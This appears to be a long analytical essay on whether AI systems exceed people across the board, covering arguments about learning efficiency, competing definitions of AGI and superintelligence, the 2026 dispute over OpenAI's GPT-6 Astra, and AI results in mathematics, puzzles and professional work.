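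One reply to the comparison with children is Zador's argument that evolution did some of the learning beforehand. A child can't have inherited anything like the contents of Llama's training text, which at 5 bits per word comes to about 5.6 × 10¹³ bits, over 9,000 times what the genome can hold. But a learner doesn't need most of those contents to become fluent, and a few bits of good design can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. With convolution, for instance, a network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the picture.

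Children also learn from what they see, and LeCun has calculated how much data that is. If a newborn is more like a trained model than an untrained one, comparing word counts overstates the gap between children and models. A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless someone stores it.

These replies explain only part of the gap. The rest is a practical problem wherever few records exist and a machine can't easily practise, as with a new disease or the habits of one company's customers.

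### Abilities that leave little trace in text

Some human abilities may not appear in the training data at all. An engineer's report describes the design that worked, but rarely how the engineer sensed early on that the first plan was failing. Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their list includes monitoring one's own performance (metacognition), switching strategy, learning throughout life, leaping to a new explanation, common sense, and understanding other people's minds and feelings. They argue that models are unreliable at these because the training data barely contain them, and that this is why AI's abilities are uneven.

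To illustrate the problem, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move, and gave each model ten attempts. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code for the board and its movable pieces, but the positions they set up were often impossible. One puzzle had White to play when Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught such errors. When the researchers gave one of the models repeated feedback, it stuck to the approach that had failed. They expect that later models may get this particular task right.

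Mineault and colleagues draw their broader evidence from long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Similarly, if mistakes occur at a constant rate, a system that completes 80% of tasks that take a person one hour will complete 50% of tasks that take about three hours. Starting from the same 80%, models since GPT-4 fall to 50% at about five hours, and people at 25. Mineault and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice and repair their mistakes better than models do.

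The human figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In the data behind it, people completed half of the tasks that took about 90 minutes. By the same formula, they reached 80% only on tasks of about four minutes. A group that mixes skilled and unskilled people would also show early failures followed by a slow decline, even if nobody repaired any mistakes. In the same data, people completed about 20% of 16-hour tasks, while Anthropic's model Mythos completes about half of tasks of that length. Models have partly made up for any lack of self-monitoring by making fewer mistakes.

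Mineault and colleagues also looked at 37 tests that companies reported when they released leading models in late 2025. Almost all of them measured abilities such as planning and logic. The clearest exceptions were a customer service test and ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, has since reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it and did well on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. These results fit Mineault and colleagues' claim that AI improves fastest at whatever people measure. But they also suggest that developers may need only a good test, not new records of how people think.

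To find out whether such records help, they propose collecting three kinds of data:

- estimates of people's hidden mental states, from psychological models fitted to large behavioural experiments
- traces of thinking in progress, such as eye movements or people's spoken descriptions of what they are doing
- brain recordings made while people carry out demanding tasks

Large brain-recording projects have so far concentrated on vision and language, which AI already handles well. Mineault and colleagues suggest using games such as chess or Diplomacy, which people will play for long periods. Researchers could compare how much a model gains from records of play alone with how much it gains from records that also show the player's thinking. They propose collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled data as a first milestone, before anyone pays for much more. In earlier studies, training audio and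 video models on brain activity improved their performance on tasks involving meaning and social understanding, which gives the proposal some support.

The best reply is that a machine can acquire an ability without being trained on a record of it. AlphaZero learned to recognise good positions that way, and reinforcement learning can teach a language model to recheck its work even if the people who wrote its training text never recorded their own checking. Mineault and colleagues accept part of this. They attribute some of the improvement on long tasks to the training that follows text prediction, and they acknowledge that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness before neuroscience can contribute. The reply is weakest for emotional intelligence, because no program can score the answer and a person may not know for months whether advice was good.

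### The arguments after the results of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence against the idea that training can only produce imitation. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis wasn't in any text that the models had learned from. Such results are hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion unless mathematics counts as a closed world like chess, in which case their argument covers much less than it first did. The results also weaken the suggestion that models can't find new explanations, at least where a computer can check the explanations.

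Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't show that machines can't surpass people. No result from 2026 weakens Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem's use.

These results weaken the argument from sample efficiency the least. The models behind them had trained on vast amounts of text and then practised on problems with checkable answers, so their success isn't evidence that machines can learn from as little data as a child does. The results also don't refute the case for cognitive dark matter in judging people's feelings, or in knowing when to abandon a plan if no test reveals that it is failing.

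## What it would mean to exceed people across the board

Whether a weakness like that matters depends on what it means for a machine to exceed people. A calculator exceeds everyone at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it exceeds them across the board. Researchers have proposed many definitions of general or superhuman ability, and people who agree on all the facts about a machine can still disagree about whether it qualifies.

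### Choices behind every definition

Any definition of exceeding people across the board has to specify which tasks count. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They recommended requiring the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, but not the ability to do physical tasks. Other definitions count only work that earns money, which leaves out tasks such as consoling a friend.

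Whether a machine exceeds people can depend on which people it is compared with. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a machine could diagnose illnesses better than 99% of adults and still be worse than every doctor. For some work, even the best specialist is too low a standard. No engineer can design an airliner alone, so a machine that beat every individual engineer might still be unable to do what an aircraft manufacturer does. Fortune (2024) describes a five-level scale from OpenAI that includes AI doing the "work of an organization".

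Cost, speed and reliability matter too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) points out that a system that fixes a coding error in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if it had to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed four times out of five.

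Testers also have to decide what tools each side may use. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, although they admit this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

Finally, a machine that is tested on many abilities gets many scores, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

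### Good and Bostrom on superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence back to him. By his definition, a machine must far surpass the cleverest person at each intellectual activity, and a single exception, such as writing limericks, would disqualify it.

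The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed this definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so the limericks would no longer matter. He also used higher baselines, describing a machine that matches one human, later matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and eventually goes far beyond that. Both definitions fit "across the board" well, but neither includes a test for whether a machine meets it.

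### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that doesn't mention people at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. An environment, μ, is a program that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

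Environments with description lengths of 3 and 10 bits get weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the shorter environment and nothing in the longer one scores 0.9/8 ≈ 0.113. An agent that earns 0.8 in the shorter one and the full reward of 1 in the longer one scores less, at 0.8/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.101.

The formula covers any kind of agent, including animals and machines unlike any that exist, and nobody has to pick the tasks. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody can calculate K. The result also depends on the computer used to define K, and a difference of only 20 bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Since the formula is a sum, an agent can make up for total failure in one environment by doing well in another, so a high total would not show that a machine exceeds people at everything.

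### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a test score measures skill, not intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, developers can buy skill with enough training data, without their system gaining any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

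intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the one that needed fewer games is far more intelligent.

By this measure, a language model could outperform every doctor and still be less intelligent than a medical student. The definition, like the comparison of machines with children, concerns how well a system learns rather than whether it does the work better than people.

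Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles so that memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, puts a system in a new game-like environment without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. This measures how efficiently the system learns during the test but doesn't account for its earlier training, so it covers only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

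### Levels and profiles from Google DeepMind

Morris and colleagues rank a system's performance by comparing it with that of adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
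| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance, as either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. They don't specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and still below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Only a superhuman general system counts as a superintelligence.

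*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. This would help track progress by distinguishing a system that can do half of all office work from one that can only play Go. Exceeding people across the board would still require the highest degree.

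Burnell and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, proposed a different method in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, and they would publish all ten percentages instead of a single score. Their baseline is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

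That baseline is much lower than the earlier one. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties might still be worse than every specialist, since a representative sample contains few specialists in any one field. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the best score depends heavily on who is sampled, so its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

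### The educated adult as a baseline

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a widely used theory of human intelligence and gave each one 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
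- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Many of the test questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% overall but 0% on storing long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones a favoured system does badly on, but notes that the definition doesn't say whether a system must act on its own initiative or may act only when prompted. A more basic limit is that the scale stops at 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring the combined skills of all educated people, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine exceeds a good lawyer at law.

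They separately define two more demanding kinds of AI, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and "Replacement AI". A Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour has no economic value. A superintelligence that cost a billion dollars an hour to run would not be a Replacement AI.

### Economic value and the ten tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This usefully measures something people already pay for. Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activities, such as artistic creation, may have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons. Another problem is that when machines make a kind of work cheap, it stops being worth much, so the remaining valuable work is increasingly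 whatever machines still do badly. A system could therefore keep improving without ever seeming to outperform humans at most valuable work.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a cruder threshold, an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game. Others require professional skill, including writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining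 three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, so it must do at least one of the three that almost nobody can do. Nearly every human would therefore fail. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bet is too strict as a test of general intelligence, but its mixture of ordinary and exceptional tasks makes it more relevant to whether AI exceeds people across the board.

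### Why an average is the wrong rule

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, and 0 on the tenth:

Arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90

Geometric mean: (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Minimum: 0

Hendrycks and colleagues give almost this case as a warning about their own total. A system with a score of 90% and no ability to store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile for that reason. Other sets of scores show how the rules differ:

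| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nine at 100, one at 30 | 93 | 89 | 81 | 30 |
| all ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all four rules as members of one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. As p falls, weaknesses count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%.

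Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. The system with nine perfect scores and one zero then has a geometric mean of 25. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be 6. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary number whenever a system scores zero in any area.

The minimum avoids this problem and is the rule that fits "across the board". A machine that excels at nine kinds of work but fails at a tenth does not exceed people across the board, however high its average. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) builds a scale on this principle. The scale uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires the system to pass a threshold in every family. For a claim about exceeding people, the threshold would be the human baseline.

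The minimum can be absurdly strict, though, if abilities are divided so finely that everyone scores zero on something. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning about new problems, but it scored 0 on one of the five skills that made up that score, working out unstated rules from feedback. A sensible compromise is to apply the minimum to broad fields of work, such as medicine, engineering or management, and to judge overall results within each field, since people can be good at their work without having every narrow skill.

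On this reading, a machine exceeds people across the board if it outperforms the best specialists in every broad field of intellectual work, at a practical cost and speed. Where the work requires an organisation, the machine must outperform the best organisation. Machines could replace a great many workers long before they met this demanding standard.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and they see no principled way to list and weight them. One model might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible model would give a very different number. People naturally choose tasks that people are good at, rather than tasks such as detecting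 electric fields in water, which they can't do, or echolocation, which dolphins do better.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier may work well on thousands of photographs and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think this mistake shows only a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people, though it would show that the classifier was far below human level if intelligence were a single quantity. They are just as sceptical of impressive results. An IQ score is informative for people because those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, but a language model's IQ score is a poor guide to what else it can do.

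Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for instance, remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in a 2022 exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, as if intelligence were a power to solve any problem. He saw intelligence as a set of mechanisms that are good at particular things. Aaronson replied that a simulation of Einstein's mind running far faster than the original would clearly be superhuman at physics, and that nobody would need a definition of intelligence to recognise this. The example shows that superhuman ability is a coherent idea,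 but not that anything could exceed people at everything, since a faster Einstein would not necessarily be better than other people at running a company.

We don't need a common scale for different abilities to say that a machine exceeds people in all of them. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, she wins under any scoring table that gives more points for better performances. The choice of table matters only when each athlete wins some events. Similarly, without a principled way to weigh medicine against law, we can't rank a machine against people if it is better at one and worse at the other, but we can if it is better at both. Good's and Bostrom's definitions already use this kind of comparison, and neither requires a single number.

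Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. The many dimensions of intelligence don't establish this forecast. A machine's different design explains its unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, but further training may raise its weaker abilities above human level too.

Some of the remaining weaknesses may also not matter. Chess programs misjudge certain blocked positions that a good player understands at a glance, yet no grandmaster can beat the best programs. But a weakness can become important when an opponent looks for it. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Until then, nobody had known that this aspect of the game mattered. A machine can surpass people in every ability that matters, but people may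 not be able to list those abilities in advance.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These definitions came into open conflict in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of the AGI era. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. According to Huxiu, when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual idea.

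Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. He had said much the same in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), months before Astra came out, so earlier models had already met whatever standard he was using.

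AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The society, which organises conferences on AGI, made a table of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, with Astra's results beside them. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Some other proposed measures had never been tried on Astra.

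Where results did exist, the standards gave different answers:

| Standard | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Able to do a wide range of tasks, at any level | Met, and by language models since 2023 |
| Efficient in unfamiliar environments (ARC-AGI-3) | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | None done, as far as Marcus knew on the day of release |

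The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas uses the first of these standards. According to the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines learned to use language, because a system that has mastered language can attempt almost anything. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a chatbot can be general without being very good. Other definitions are far stronger, including one listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that requires AI to do everything better than the smartest humans. On Morris and colleagues' scale, Agüera y Arcas's AGI is only Emerging, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional.

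Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the testing conditions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that kept its earlier reasoning available from step to step. Both scores are informative, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but only the standard setup tests every company's models in the same way. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize itself warns against taking even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes independent researchers with similar doubts, who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts.

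In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He had already argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high test scores with flexibility. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the definition based on an educated adult and then judged Astra by the ten tasks. The two standards measure different things, so a person can consistently hold both, but only if they say which one they mean by "AGI".

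The AGI Society also raised the problem of what counts as a single system. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. Turning arbitrary proofs into such a form is one of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, so Astra had done at least one instance of it. Which model did which part matters for a claim about Astra, but it may not matter for a claim about whether AI exceeds people, since a company can use both models together.

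Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster. That is surprising, because the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. His verdict may reflect the tasks he gave Astra more than its abilities. But he was comparing it with a capable expert working in their own field, a baseline the executives had left out, and a machine that exceeds people across the board has to beat such experts in every field.

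## Where AI systems exceed people and where they do not, as of late 2026

In 2026 AI systems overtook the world's best specialists at solving open mathematical problems. But in November they were still worse than the staff of one small research organisation at its everyday work. On other tasks, how they compare with people depends heavily on which people take part, what the test requires and who marks it.

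### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem is one that every mathematician who tried it has failed to solve, so the human baseline is the best the whole profession has managed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

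Ranking problems by fame guards against the suspicion, reasonable in the summer, that AI was solving only the problems that happened to suit it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from questions that one man, Paul Erdős, posed in the twentieth century.

The results OpenAI released on 6 October cover most broad areas of mathematics. An unreleased model produced 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% fully solve a problem and another 27% settle special cases. At least three meet the standard for a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

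OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 previously unsolved problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including those failures, which is less than many universities pay a mathematician for two months.

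Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the solutions. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model had learned it from people, but nobody had told the model where the technique would work.

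### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous open problem of all fell on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex values of s for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros control how far the number of primes differs from a smooth formula's estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million.

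Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's language model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Several checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been proven unable to accept a false one.

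In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on.

On the same day, another mathematician posted a human attempt, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

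*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment in which Yudkowsky argued that the proof ends the debate over cherry-picking, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. He is right that nobody could have chosen it afterwards for being easy, but it is still only one problem.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

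On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in theoretical computer science, with a computer-checked proof. The new method solves a 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, so for any fixed c above zero, it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Many other results relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support.

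Anthropic published a refutation of its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, noted on the blog Computational Complexity that human researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### How much people contributed

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, credits AI with solving a problem only if AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas. It withheld credit in one case because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning.

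For some mathematical results, the human and AI contributions are easy to separate. OpenAI says that almost all of its October results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People chose the problems and built the model but did little else.

In August, a team of Claude agents began translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and they finished in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but "wrote no mathematics" and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents were filling in every detail of a proof that mathematicians had already published, not discovering a new one.

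The Riemann proof needed much more human direction. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he thought of combining two methods that had worked on a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting for trying them on the real one. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. When the argument needed a chain of constructions, Claude proposed a length of √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline of the discovery begins with one of OpenAI's AI-generated results from 6 October, so part of the human contribution was recognizing that the result was useful.

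An earlier attempt had much less guidance. In August Anthropic reported that a staff member had told an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. The comparison suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered, although the model may also have improved between August and November.

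People are still working to understand the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide for human readers within two days, but the guide relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the centre of research because he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers would find all sorts of further uses for them. Machines are now better than people at mathematics if it consists only of finding proofs, but the evidence is much weaker if it also includes explaining why a theorem is true in a form that others can use.

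### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests a seemingly basic ability, working out how a new game works. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game in it, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79%. The score depends partly on how many actions a system uses, so a system can finish a game and still lose marks for taking unnecessary actions.

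Machines already compare well with ordinary players on the number of actions they take. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the median person is a modest baseline, since someone who plays puzzle games every day would also beat it. The comparison also counts only actions within the game, leaving out how much a model reasoned between moves and how much practice on similar games its developers gave it once they knew what the test looked like.

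### Professional work

Coding and mathematics benchmarks usually compare models with one another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on the software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These scores show that models have different weak spots. When one company's model is weak where another's is strong, the weakness can't be a limit of the general method. The scores don't show whether either model is better than a good engineer.

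Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by testing models on its own staff's work. In an early version of the test, in February 2026, one researcher tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks that the group does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background and use the right tools, as a staff member would, and the researchers judge the result by the standard they apply to one another. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks.

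In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, even though the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's general index.

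A model can score 82% on average and still have a pass rate of zero. Suppose a report must satisfy 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only about 2% of attempts (0.82²⁰). An employer may have to check the whole report to find the errors, which can take nearly as long as writing it.

The faults Hong found weren't evenly spread, though. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last fault is serious because a system that can't detect that its draft is worse than a colleague's has no basis for revising it.

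Epoch AI's staff are a demanding baseline because they set the tasks, do them all the time and mark the results, but they all work for one employer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work, with 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers in 11 fields, such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Their test is therefore good for tracking the best models' progress but can't show how AI compares with people across the economy.

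Paid freelance work offers a baseline that no AI company chose. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including architectural plans, animations and video games. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Every model in that first round is now more than a year old, so the figure is a starting point for measuring progress and doesn't describe today's systems.

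### Task length and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised a way to compare people and machines on one scale. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

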